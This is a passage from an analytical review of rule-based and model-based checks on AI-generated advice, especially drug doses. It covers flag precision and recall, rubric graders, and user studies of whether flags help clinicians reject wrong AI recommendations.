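- Both *C* and not-*C* are possible, so the rules allow the claim but don't require it.

For the patient with an eGFR of 38, the rules contradict "the daily dose is 2,000 mg" and imply "the daily dose should not exceed 1,000 mg". They allow "the daily dose is 500 mg" but don't require it, because they would also allow 750 mg. The word "consistent" describes both the second and third statements, even though the rules prove only the second.

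A solver can sometimes reach a verdict even when a value is missing. Suppose the advice is 1,500 mg of metformin twice a day and nobody has measured the patient's eGFR. A simple engine that needs the eGFR to choose a rule would return "cannot be decided", but a solver can show that 3,000 mg a day breaks one of the three rules whatever the eGFR is.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells software that checks a language model's answers against a customer's rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the procedure. The customer uploads a document of rules, and the software turns it into formal rules and a list of variables. It also produces a report linking each rule and variable to the statements it came from, so the customer can review them. The customer then writes test questions and answers. In use, a language model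 translates each new answer into values for the variables, and the software checks those values against the rules.

*VERAFI* (2025), a paper on checking financial answers, traces the approach to work by Bayless and colleagues. In their method, a language model translates the document into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, and stores a plain-language version beside each formal rule.

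The product's results resemble those in the metformin example. "VALID" means that the answer agrees with the rules, as far as the variables capture it. "INVALID" means that the answer contradicts the rules, and this result can list the rules it contradicts, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningInvalidFinding*. Other results amount to "cannot be decided". The software returns "TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS" when confidence in the translation falls below a threshold, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. It returns "impossible" when the premises are faulty or the rules conflict with each other, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*.

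The checks report problems but do not block answers. The customer's software can then show the answer, have the language model rewrite it, or ask the user to clarify the question, so a doctor or employee using the product may never see a flag.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. AWS also advertises accuracy of up to 99%, but this is the company's own figure, and a maximum is little guide to typical performance. The guarantee covers only the reasoning done after the answer is translated into logic. If the translation records 1,000 mg a day when the advice was 2,000 mg, the solver will correctly conclude that 1,000 mg is allowed.

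AWS warns that accuracy depends on the translation, and that the software doesn't check statements for which it has no variable. AWS gives the example of a student who says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the software may return "VALID".

This design requires translating both the rules and each answer the model writes. A mistake in translating the rules affects every case they cover, but experts can look for it before anyone uses the system. The system translates each answer while the user is waiting, with no expert there to review it, though a mistake at that stage affects only that answer.

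Evidence from contract review also suggests that extracting the facts is the hard part. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that uses a solver called Z3 to check contracts against an organisation's policies. Its F1 score for finding breaches was 30.8 points higher than the best method that only prompted a language model. Prompts that told the model to reason in a structured way gave no meaningful improvement over simply asking. The researchers concluded that the main constraint was extracting precise facts, not reasoning about them.

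PolicyGuard reports a breach only when it finds evidence for every fact that the rule requires. This should reduce false flags, but if the extraction step overlooks one of those facts, PolicyGuard misses the breach instead of returning "cannot be decided".

*PL-Guard* (2026) uses a policy written in ProbLog, a language in which facts can have probabilities. These probabilities can represent uncertainty about what the advice means. Suppose there is a 70% chance that "1,000 mg" is the amount of each of two daily doses and a 30% chance that it is the daily total. If the patient's eGFR is 38, the advice has a 70% chance of breaking K2. A designer can choose how high that chance must be to trigger a flag.

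Researchers have also tried to check the translations themselves, for example by translating a statement into logic and back to see whether its meaning has changed. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that even translations that pass this test need review by a qualified expert before anyone uses them in medical devices or other safety-critical systems.

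A translation can be wrong and still lead to the right verdict, so checking only the final verdicts can miss translation errors. If the program reads 1,000 mg twice a day as 1,500 mg twice a day, the advice breaks K2 either way. A developer who counted only correct verdicts would not notice such a mistake until it changed the verdict on a dose closer to the limit. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues on detecting errors of this kind.

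### A second language model that applies written criteria

The third design keeps the rules in ordinary language. Experts write criteria, and a second language model judges whether the advice meets each one. This takes little programming and can cover requirements that are hard to express in numbers, such as explaining when to seek urgent care. But because the second model both reads the advice and applies the criteria, there may be no record of, for example, which dose it read.

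Developers already grade medical language models this way. A grader judges each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and those judgements determine the score. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score falls when an answer contains a medical error.

One study used questions and rubrics from three medical benchmarks. A language model answered the questions, and a second model then inserted one error into a copy of each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined a sample of 117 pairs of answers, and two of them reviewed each pair. In 80.3% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

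The researchers measured how often the rubric gave the original answer a higher score than the altered copy, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the original scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A perfect rubric would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. For example, if the original scores higher in 35 of 100 pairs, ties in 50 and scores lower in 15, the result is 0.60. HealthBench scored highest of the three benchmarks, at 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which has about 2 criteria per question to HealthBench's roughly 11, scored close to 0.5.

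Ties were the most common result in all three benchmarks. They were still the most common when the researchers regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with two other language models, so a single weak grader can't explain the pattern.

On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher than the version with an error in most pairs for only 3 of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors rubrics caught least often, even though the reviewers agreed these errors could change a patient's care. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score practically unchanged.

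Rubrics miss such errors when no criterion mentions the fact that has changed. Suppose a criterion is "adjusts metformin for reduced kidney function". For the patient with an eGFR of 38, the advice "reduce metformin to 1,500 mg a day because of the kidneys" could meet that criterion, although it breaks K2. To catch the error, the criterion would need to state the 1,000 mg limit.

A separate experiment supports this explanation. Farrow and colleagues compared general rubrics with specific ones on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. The most specific rubrics consisted mainly of facts to check. When they removed those criteria, the AUROC for the hardest errors fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

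In the main study, criteria written for a particular question reached an AUROC of 0.61, while general criteria shared across questions reached 0.54. This gap is a problem for checking advice in everyday use, because a doctor's new question has no rubric of its own. A live system would have to rely on general criteria or generate specific ones for each new question.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each of the 13 types of error. Graders then detected 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors in a subset of HealthBench. But they also often marked real studies as invented, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. The criteria also named the exact types of error that the researchers had inserted, and a live system wouldn't have that help.

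In the second remedy, software split each answer into claims, searched for outside evidence on each one, and marked those the evidence did not support. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. The software picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubric had missed. But it also marked at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those marks may point to real mistakes, but nobody verified the claims, so up to 55.3% of the original answers may have been falsely flagged.

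All of these errors were inserted deliberately, and a language model's own errors may be easier or harder to catch. A designer should also avoid letting the model that wrote the advice judge it. Handschuh and colleagues call this arrangement "Self-Judge" and warn that the model may misjudge the advice in the same cases where it gets the advice wrong.

### What the system does with a mismatch

Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue includes several alternatives to showing the user a flag, but it gives measurements for only a few, and none of these concern drug advice.

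| Pattern | How it would work on advice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model as Sensor | A language model extracts facts with quotes, and rules decide which to accept | Measured on contracts |
| Read-Back Check | A second reader extracts the facts from a finished text, and rules compare them with the intended facts | Figures from one hackathon project; the researchers haven't built it |
| Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | Rules admit the advice, refuse it with a reason or narrow the choices | One demonstration run |
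| Critique and Repair | The language model gets its advice back with the problem stated and tries again, up to a limit | Measured on drafts of rules |
| Division by Competence | Rules decide the cases they cover, and a person gets the rest | One demonstration run |
| Fail-Safe Union | The most cautious verdict from any source counts, and so does silence | Figures from hackathon projects |

The hackathon figures come from files that the competing teams published, and Handschuh and colleagues didn't repeat the tests. In the Read-Back project, a second reader reduced the share of 2,078 instructions with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2%. That check requires a record of what the text was supposed to say. It would suit a system that stores a dose in a field before a language model writes the sentence, but advice that starts as free text has no separate record of the intended dose to compare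 it with.

Critique and Repair works better when the message explains how to fix the error. In the researchers' test, a language model had written rules with faulty punctuation. The message "expected ';'" led to a successful repair at the first request in 5 of 10 runs, while a message that explained the fix did so in all 10. A dose check could likewise tell the model that the daily dose must not exceed 1,000 mg, rather than just report that K2 failed.

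But repair can also spoil correct advice. In the table of extraction errors, the program wrongly read a reduction to 500 mg twice a day as 2,000 mg a day. If the system sent the resulting false warning back to the language model, the model might lower a dose that was already right. As with automatic override, the doctor would see only the new dose and couldn't catch the mistake.

Fail-Safe Union is designed for cases where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In one hackathon project, a system had to decide which of 500 synthetic invoices to pay, and it should have refused 300 of them. A language model alone paid 178 of those 300 and code checks alone paid 89, while the combination paid none. The combination also held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the language model alone. In a test on another set, before the team added more checks, the combination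 paid 29 of 600 invoices that it should have refused.

Doses fit this pattern less well, because both too little and too much of a drug can harm a patient. A designer could still show a flag whenever either the rules or a second language model found a problem. This would miss fewer errors than either check alone, but the user would see the false flags from both.

Whatever the pattern, the software should distinguish a check that couldn't run from one that passed. Handschuh and colleagues found a system whose code recorded "yes" whenever it couldn't reach the language model acting as judge. In a dose check, the same mistake would mark unchecked advice as passed.

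### Tests on clinical advice

Research on language models and clinical guidelines has mostly measured how good the advice is, and much less often whether rules can catch bad advice. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* (van Kruijsdijk, Pieters and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to deliver guidelines to kidney specialists, reports that language models generally followed cancer guidelines moderately to highly well, with more mixed results in other fields. In common cases of high blood pressure, their advice was less accurate and less safe than experts' decisions. Most of the studies used simulated cases, and none compared the language models with established rule-based tools, so they can't show how often such a tool would have flagged wrong advice or objected to correct advice.

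*LEANGUARD* also cites a 2026 paper by Singh and colleagues that checks clinical reports against formalised medical knowledge, a method close to the solver design. But a report can state findings without recommending a treatment, so success on reports wouldn't show that the method works on doses.

The clinicians in Farrow and colleagues' study judged how serious the inserted errors were, but did not use the graders' results to decide whether to accept an answer. The study therefore measures what the graders missed, but does not test what a doctor would do with a flag.

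## How well do flags pick out the model's errors?

The chance that flagged advice is wrong depends on how accurate the model and the rules are, and how often they make the same mistake. Simple arithmetic shows how much each factor matters and helps in interpreting the few published measurements.

### What a mismatch means

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 80% right, and a set of rules gets 85% of the same questions right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the rules are right 85% of the time whether or not the model is.

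| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules right | 680 (no flag) | 170 (flag) | 850 |
| Rules wrong | 120 (flag) | 30 (no flag) | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 290 flags the user sees, 170 are on wrong advice, so precision is 59%. The rules miss 30 of the model's 200 errors, so recall is 85%. Advice without a flag is right in 680 of 710 cases (96%), compared with 80% for all the model's advice.

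Now suppose the developers replace the model with one that is right on 97% of the questions and keep the same rules. The new model makes only 30 errors, and the rules catch about 26 of them. But the rules still get 15% of the other 970 cases wrong, which produces about 145 false flags. The user sees about 171 flags, and only 15% of them are on wrong advice. The rules still catch 85% of the errors, but there are far fewer errors to catch. With the same rules, a more accurate model therefore leads to a larger share of false flags, so anyone who updates a model needs to measure the precision of its flags again.

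Independence is a generous assumption, because rules and models often share data. If the model that is right on 80% of cases is wrong together with the rules on 100 cases instead of 30, the model is wrong alone on 100 cases and the rules are wrong alone on 50. That gives 150 flags with a precision of 67%, which is higher than before, but the rules now miss half of the model's errors.

| | Flags | Precision | Recall | Advice without a flag that is right |
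|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on 80%, independent errors | 290 | 59% | 85% | 96% |
| Model right on 97%, independent errors | about 171 | 15% | 85% | 99% |
| Model right on 80%, both wrong on 100 cases | 150 | 67% | 50% | 88% |

A developer who checked only the flags would think the rules in the last row were the best of the three. Shared errors never produce a flag on a yes-or-no question, so a developer can find them only by checking some of the unflagged advice. With three or more possible answers, a few shared errors do produce flags, because the model and the rules can give different wrong answers.

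The same arithmetic gives a useful general result. Let *m* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *r* the share the rules get wrong, and *b* the share both get wrong. For yes-or-no questions:

precision of flags = (*m* − *b*) / (*m* + *r* − 2*b*)

More than half of the flags are on wrong advice only when the rules are more accurate than the model (*m* is larger than *r*), however much their errors overlap. A system that automatically switched every flagged answer would end up with the rules' answers, so the weaker model's accuracy would rise from 80% to 85% and the stronger model's would fall from 97% to 85%.

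### Rules that judge only some cases

The rules discussed so far apply to every case, but many rules apply only in certain circumstances. Such a rule can be more accurate than the model where it applies and still miss most of the model's errors.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) measures this on scientific data, not AI advice. The researchers created synthetic records like those that software extracts from published papers, and added seven kinds of errors. In the main test, 15% of the records were wrong. One check tested whether the quantities in a record satisfied a known physical relationship, and 99.8% of the records it flagged were wrong. But it worked only on records that included certain extra quantities, and about 60% of the errors were in records without them. It caught 82% of the errors in the records it could check, which was 33% of all errors.

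Combining this check with others, including an audit by a model, raised recall to 81% and lowered precision to 85%. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so they knew where every one was. With real advice, someone has to find the errors first, so recall is much harder to measure than precision.

### Model assertions

For each of their six assertions, Kang and colleagues picked 50 random examples that had triggered it and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong.

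| Assertion | Precision |
|---|---|
| A newsreader's attributes should stay the same within a scene | 100% |
| A heart rhythm should not change and change back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Three vehicles should not overlap heavily | 100% |
| Lidar and camera should find the same vehicles | 98% |
| A vehicle should not briefly vanish from a video | 96% |
| A vehicle should not appear only for a moment | 88% |

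These figures are high, but each rests on only 50 examples. Even 50 correct flags out of 50 are compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 6%. The models also made many errors. The television footage came from segments already known to be problematic, and the heart-rhythm network was right only about 71% of the time before further training. The same assertions would probably have lower precision on a better model.

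Precision is also high because most of these assertions check for outputs that can't all be right. If a car disappears from one frame of a video and returns in the next, the model has almost certainly made a mistake. By contrast, a rule that compares one dose with an expert's limit can flag a correct dose, because the limit may not suit the patient.

Kang and colleagues looked only at examples that had triggered an assertion, so their results don't measure recall, the share of the model's errors that the assertions catch. The figures in the table would be the same even if the model made a hundred other errors for each one an assertion caught.

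They also tested whether assertions find errors that a confidence score would miss. For each of the three video assertions, they took the ten errors in which the model had been most confident and compared its confidence with that for all the vehicles it had detected. The model was more confident in some of these errors than in 94% of its detections. A system that sent a person only the least confident half of detections would have missed them. Because the researchers selected the most confident errors, the test doesn't show how common such errors are.

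### Rule mismatch compared with confidence

Lee and Teo more directly compared how well five warning signs picked out the network's errors in grading stroke patients' movements. One was mismatch with the rules. Three came from the network's probabilities: its confidence in its answer, the margin between its top two answers, and entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across the grades. The fifth was disagreement among three separately trained copies of the network.

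Each warning sign scores every movement by how likely the network's grade is to be wrong. The researchers compared the scores using the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, they ranked the movements from most to least suspicious and measured precision and recall at each point down the list. The area is roughly the average precision as recall rises from zero to 100%.

Suppose a network gets 3 of 10 grades wrong, and a warning sign ranks those errors first, third and sixth. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first error, 2 out of 3 at the second and 3 out of 6 at the third. The score is the average of these, 0.72. A perfect ranking would put all three errors at the top and score 1. A random ranking of many cases scores about the same as the share of wrong predictions, here 0.3. A score of 0.5 is therefore good if 10% of predictions are wrong, but no better than chance if half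 of them are.

| Warning sign | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Mismatch with the rules | 0.64 |
| Disagreement among three copies of the network | 0.52 |
| Confidence, margin and entropy | 0.46 to 0.49 |

Lee and Teo don't report the share of wrong predictions, but the network's F1 scores of 83% and 81% suggest that it got about a fifth of the grades wrong. In the user study, it was wrong on 4 of 14 cases (29%), a proportion chosen to roughly match its usual performance. The chance level is therefore probably between 0.2 and 0.3. All five warning signs did better than that, and rule mismatch did best.

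The lead over the three copies is 0.12, with no margin of error reported. The data came from only 25 people, each repeating the same movement, so a few unusual patients could change the result considerably.

The figure of 0.64 averages over every possible cut-off, while users saw a single set of verdicts, so it is also not the precision of the flags they saw. Lee and Teo don't give precision and recall for those flags, so readers can't tell how many were false or how many errors went unflagged.

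The higher score supports their conclusion that the rules capture information that the network's confidence doesn't fully reflect. But they tested each warning sign separately, so it's unclear whether ranking by both mismatch and confidence would do better than ranking by mismatch alone.

### Are the rules just better than the network?

A simpler explanation for the result is that the rules grade movements more accurately than the network does, in which case a disagreement would be a good sign that the network is wrong. The published scores seem to support this. The three best rules scored 0.93 for range of motion and 0.90 for compensation (0.91 overall), while the network's F1 scores were 0.83 and 0.81.

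There are two reasons to doubt that comparison. The first is that the table of rule scores doesn't specify which measure it uses, and accuracy can differ a lot from F1. Suppose 90 of 100 movements deserve grade 2 and 10 deserve grade 0. A rule that always gives grade 2 has an accuracy of 90%, but its F1 score averaged over the two grades is only 47%, because it never gives grade 0 and so scores zero on that grade.

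The scores may not describe the rules' combined verdict. They fall steadily as the set grows from three rules to ten, as they would if each were the average of the individual rules' scores. The results for range of motion with the decision-tree method allow a check. The score is 0.9297 for three rules and 0.9074 for four. If these are averages, the first three rules' scores total 2.789 and the first four total 3.630, so the fourth rule scored 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.83, 0.80, 0.76, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.61 for the next six rules.

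For both aspects of the movement and all four ways of setting thresholds, no implied score is higher than the one before it, as we would expect if the rules were ranked from best to worst. Combined verdicts would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the 0.91 is probably the average score of three separate rules. Their accuracy when combined could be higher or lower.

The second doubt concerns how the researchers chose the rules. They tested the network on one person at a time, after training it on everyone else. They say in one place that they ranked the rules by "held-out performance" and in another by "validation performance". If the held-out data belonged to the person being tested, the researchers used that person's correct grades to choose the rules. A clinic couldn't do this for a new patient, because nobody would know the correct grades yet.

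Such a choice could make a large difference. Each stroke survivor contributed 20 videos on average. If 20 rules each had an 80% chance of grading any video correctly, about four of them would be expected to get at least 18 of a patient's 20 videos right by luck alone. Picking the best three for each patient would then usually give a score of 90% or more, even though no rule was really better than 80%. If this happened in the study, it would inflate the 0.64 for rule mismatch as well as the rules' own scores. Choosing the rules on one group of patients and testing them on another would show whether it did.

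If the rules are more accurate than the network, it is fair to ask why the network gives the advice. In the first example with 1,000 cases, someone who always followed the rules would be right 850 times. A user who accepts all the unflagged advice is right on 680 cases and still has to settle 290 mismatches. Siding with the rules on every mismatch adds 170 correct answers, which only matches the 850 from the rules alone. To do better, the user has to settle more than 170 of the 290 mismatches correctly, or about 59%.

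The network can still be worth keeping, because if the user settled every mismatch correctly, the total would be 970, far more than either the network or the rules could achieve alone. But the rules could equally well give the advice, with the network as the check. Lee and Teo showed participants the network's grade in both conditions of their study and added the rules in one. No condition offered only the rules' verdict, so the study can't show whether the network contributed anything.

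### How well learned error-detection rules do

Learned rules about which conditions accompany a model's errors have been tested more, though mostly without experts' knowledge of the field. Kricheli and colleagues tested them on three collections of photographs. The model gave each object a broad label and a specific one, and a photograph counted as an error if either label was wrong. They compared the rules with a second neural network trained to predict the model's errors.

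The F1 scores for detecting errors are hard to judge without knowing how often the model was wrong. A system that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the error rate *e*, so its F1 score is 2*e* / (1 + *e*). The third column below applies this formula to the share of wrong specific labels. Some broad labels may also have been wrong, so these figures are minimums.

| Photographs | Specific label wrong | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of the neural detector | F1 of the learned rules |
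|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 46% | at least 63% | 80% | 83% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 14% | at least 25% | 69% | 78% |
| OpenImage, 36 classes | 42% | at least 59% | 64% | 66% |

The rules beat the neural detector on all three collections. They did far better than flagging everything on ImageNet, but were at most 7 points ahead of it on OpenImage. Many of the rules' conditions were predictions from additional models trained on the same photographs, so some of the rules' advantage may come from those predictions rather than from the use of rules.

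The same caution applies to the method's first test. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) used it on models that use GPS data to tell whether someone is walking, cycling, driving or travelling by bus or train. The F1 score for detecting errors was 0.875 for the best model of the time and reached 0.984 for another. But if a model were wrong 90% of the time, flagging everything would score 0.95. High error rates are realistic in this field, because a model trained without scooter journeys must misclassify them.

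*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) tests a method closer to expert rules. A language model turned word problems into equations, and a domain expert listed possible warning signs, such as too many equations. An algorithm then used about 100 examples with known answers to choose the signs associated with errors. The system sent about a third of the answers back for correction and achieved over 90% of the accuracy it would have reached by sending them all back.

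This doesn't mean the rules caught 90% of the errors, because accuracy also counts answers that were right from the start. If 80 of 100 answers were right at first and sending every answer back raised that to 90, a system could keep 90% of that accuracy (81 right answers) by fixing a single error.

### When can error-detection rules improve a model?

Withdrawing suspect predictions raises precision only if they are wrong more often than average. Shakarian and colleagues' formula for the size of the gain also fits the 1,000 cases if all the advice counts as one class. The rules flag 29% of the advice, and 58.6% of that is wrong, compared with 20% overall. The gain is (0.29 / 0.71) × (0.586 − 0.2), or about 0.16, so precision rises from 80% for all advice to 96% for advice without a flag. The proof doesn't assume independent errors, so the formula also holds when the rules and the model share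 100 errors, although the gain is then only 8 points.

Xi and colleagues had earlier proved that if a rule picks out no more predictions than the model gets wrong, precision can't rise by more than the share of all predictions that are both picked out and wrong. In the earlier example of the camera that loses sight of the wrist, the rule picked out 20 of 100 predictions, and 12 of those were wrong. Precision could therefore rise by at most 12 points, and it rose by 10.

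Changing a label has a stricter limit than withdrawing it. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling can't raise the new class's precision unless the moved cases belong to that class at a higher rate than the cases the model had already put there. Suppose the network has predicted grade 1 for 100 cases and is right about 75 of them, and that 7 of the 20 lost-wrist cases are truly grade 1. Moving all 20 into grade 1 gives 82 correct predictions out of 120, so precision for that grade falls from 75% to 68%.

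These results come from a fixed set of cases. They carry over to new patients only if the condition still tends to occur with errors in their cases, and a different camera or a better network could change that. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "distribution invariant" if it continues to pick out errors across a range of settings, and they suggest that contradictory labels meet this standard.

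Withdrawing a label that contradicts another doesn't always raise precision, because a contradiction doesn't show which label is wrong. Suppose a model's "tank" label is right 80% of the time, and ten photographs are labeled with both "tank" and the name of a rocket launcher. If nine of the ten show tanks, withdrawing the "tank" label from all ten would lower its precision, because the label is right more often in these photographs than in general.

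A condition can also raise precision while most of its flags are false, as happens with the model that is right on 97% of cases. Whether such flags are worth showing depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Certifying the Error-Detection Value of Functional Dependencies without Ground Truth* (2026) works this out for rules that look for errors in data tables. Compared with having no flags:

value of flags = (correct flags × cost of a missed error) − (false flags × cost of a false flag)

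The errors that the rules miss don't appear in this formula, because they would also go unnoticed without flags. A rule with low recall can therefore still be worth having. With the 97% model, there are about 5.7 false flags for each correct one, so the flags are worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 5.7 times as much harm as a false flag. With the 80% model and independent errors, the ratio is only 0.7.

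The formula holds only if every correct flag prevents an error. If users rejected the wrong advice after just half of the correct flags, the rules would be worth using with the 97% model only if a missed error did more than 11 times as much harm as a false flag.

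## Do flags help people reject wrong advice?

A flag prevents an error only if the user responds by rejecting the advice. Lee and Teo tested this with 21 people who graded stroke patients' movements with and without flags. Their results are encouraging, but the study is small and some of its figures are inconsistent. Experiments on unsafe drug doses, second opinions and conflicting advice didn't use rule flags, but they help show when flags are likely to work.

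### The RuleEdit experiment

Nine of the participants were occupational therapists or physiotherapists who had worked with stroke patients. The other twelve, whom Lee and Teo call novices, were students and health workers with little experience of stroke rehabilitation.

Everyone first graded 14 videos alone. They then completed two rounds of 14 decisions each. In one round, they saw the network's grade, its confidence and the three measurements that contributed most to the grade. In the other, they also saw a table showing where the rules disagreed with the network. The researchers varied which round came first. The network was right ten times and wrong four times in each round.

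| | Without flags | With flags | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grade correct, before seeing the network's | 67.7% | 67.9% | 0.86 |
| Final grade correct | 69.7% | 82.0% | below 0.001 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 41.6% | 62.1% | below 0.05 |
| Correct advice accepted | 88.1% | 95.2% | below 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the flags had no effect. With the network's advice but no flags, participants did only two points better than they had alone, and about one point worse than the network. With flags, they did better than they had alone and better than the network. They scored 12.3 points higher with flags than without, which is about 1.7 more correct grades out of 14.

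Participants with flags accepted wrong advice less often and also rejected correct advice less often, so the flags didn't just make them more suspicious of the network. But they still accepted 38% of the wrong advice.

About 7 of the 12.3 points of improvement came from cases where the network was right, not from catching its errors. We get this figure by multiplying the share of correct advice that participants accepted by how often the network was right. About 2 of the 7 points arise because the network happened to be right more often in the decisions with flags (73.0%) than in those without (70.8%). Both figures should be 71.4%, or ten out of 14, so some decisions are probably missing. The remaining 5 or so points suggest that the rule table also reassured people. A therapist who sees all three rules agree with the network has a reason to keep a grade they might otherwise have changed.

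### Therapists and novices

Both groups graded more accurately with flags, but neither group on its own rejected significantly more wrong advice.

| | Without flags | With flags | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapists** | | | |
| Final grade correct | 70.2% | 83.4% | below 0.05 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 42.3% | 56.1% | 0.40 |
| Correct advice accepted | 86.4% | 98.9% | below 0.01 |
| **Novices** | | | |
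| Final grade correct | 69.4% | 81.0% | below 0.05 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 41.1% | 66.7% | 0.1 |
| Correct advice accepted | 89.4% | 92.5% | 0.34 |

The clearest change among the therapists was that they almost stopped rejecting correct advice. Each of the nine therapists saw four wrong grades per condition, which gives only about 36 decisions on wrong advice, and the number of rejections rose from about 15 to about 20. The novices' rejections of wrong advice rose from about 20 to 32 out of 48.

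The novices' larger rise doesn't show that flags help novices more. With so few decisions, the difference between the groups could easily be chance, and Lee and Teo don't report a test of it. The finding that flags help people reject wrong advice therefore depends on combining the two groups, where rejections rose from about 35 to about 52 out of 84.

### Problems with the figures and the design

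Lee and Teo report in their summary that flags improved performance by 14.16%. This is the gain in percentage points from participants' first grades to their final grades with flags, so it also includes the effects of the network's advice and of a second look at the video. The difference between the two conditions, 12.3 points, is a better measure of what the flags added. It falls to 12.1 after adjusting for the slightly better first grades in the condition with flags.

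Two of the study's measures of harm, "AI harm" and "changed to wrong", have the same formal definition but different values. Both count cases in which a participant's first grade was right and the final one was wrong. Without flags, "AI harm" is 8.29% of decisions and "changed to wrong" is 12.72%.

The other published figures explain the gap. Without flags, the participant, the network or both were right in 86.17% of cases, and the network was right in 70.76%, so only the participant was right in 15.41%. Lee and Teo report that participants started with the right grade and rejected the network's wrong advice in 7.12% of cases. Subtracting this from 15.41% leaves 8.29%, which is their figure for AI harm. The same calculation for the condition with flags gives their figure of 3.70%. So "AI harm" must count only cases where the network was wrong, a restriction that the printed definition omits.

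That leaves 4.4% of decisions made without flags and 1.0% of those made with flags, in which people replaced a correct grade with one that neither they nor the network had given. These changes are odd if participants were only weighing their own grade against the network's. Participants gave their first grades in a separate round, so some may simply have graded the same video differently the second time.

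Lee and Teo also report the results for wrong advice inconsistently, with a p-value below 0.05 for rejection and below 0.01 for acceptance. Participants either accept or reject the advice, so the two rates add up to 100% and a test of either should give the same p-value. Both statements are true if that value is below 0.01, so this may only be inconsistent labelling. Without the exact value, it is safer to rely on the weaker claim, p < 0.05.

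Each person saw only four wrong grades per condition. The researchers chose the cases and didn't report how often the flags were right on them. If the rules worked unusually well on those videos, the flags would look more useful than they are, and testing more participants on the same videos wouldn't fix this.

Lee and Teo also say that the network's output stayed the same across conditions, which suggests that participants saw the same cases in both. Someone who saw the flags first might remember them in the round without flags. That would shrink the measured difference between the two conditions, so the flags' true effect could be larger than the study found.

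The study compared rule flags with no flags and had no other comparison group. A group with random flags would show whether any prompt to look again improves decisions. Such a prompt probably doesn't explain the whole result, because random flags would also cast doubt on correct advice, and participants accepted more correct advice with rule flags than without them. Flagging the network's least confident grades is a more plausible alternative to rule flags, because low confidence identified the network's errors better than chance, though less well than rule mismatch did. Participants could see the confidence score in both conditions, but they had to decide for themselves when it was low enough to worry about.

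The manuscript names no journal or conference, so it is unclear whether it has been through peer review.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

The help flags can give depends on how many errors people would catch without them. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured this for drug doses in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

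Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. The doctor assessed the patient, chose doses of fluids and vasopressors, saw an AI recommendation and chose the doses again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all six recommendations themselves, and two were unsafe because they called for far too much or far too little of at least one treatment.

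Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The paper's summary reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations, but that figure also includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Stopping a safe recommendation isn't always a mistake, because doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis.

These doctors caught far more wrong advice than Lee and Teo's participants did without flags, probably because an extreme dose is easier to notice than a slightly wrong grade for an arm movement. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" may have raised the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped.

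The rules that nearly all experts accept tend to cover extreme errors, like the four sepsis hazards described earlier, and experts are likely to notice many of those errors without a flag. Even perfect flags could have stopped only about 13 more unsafe recommendations in this study. The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure, so flags might matter more on a real ward, where doctors are tired and have several patients waiting.

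Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more after an unsafe recommendation (960 fixations on average) than after a safe one (700). But they didn't look significantly more at the AI's explanations, the monitor or the chart. Perhaps they remembered the patient's readings from their first assessment. If they didn't, a flag that named the relevant reading might have led them to check it again, but the study didn't test this.

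Doctors who doubt a recommendation can also ask for help. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Those with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked more often than senior doctors (70% versus 28%).

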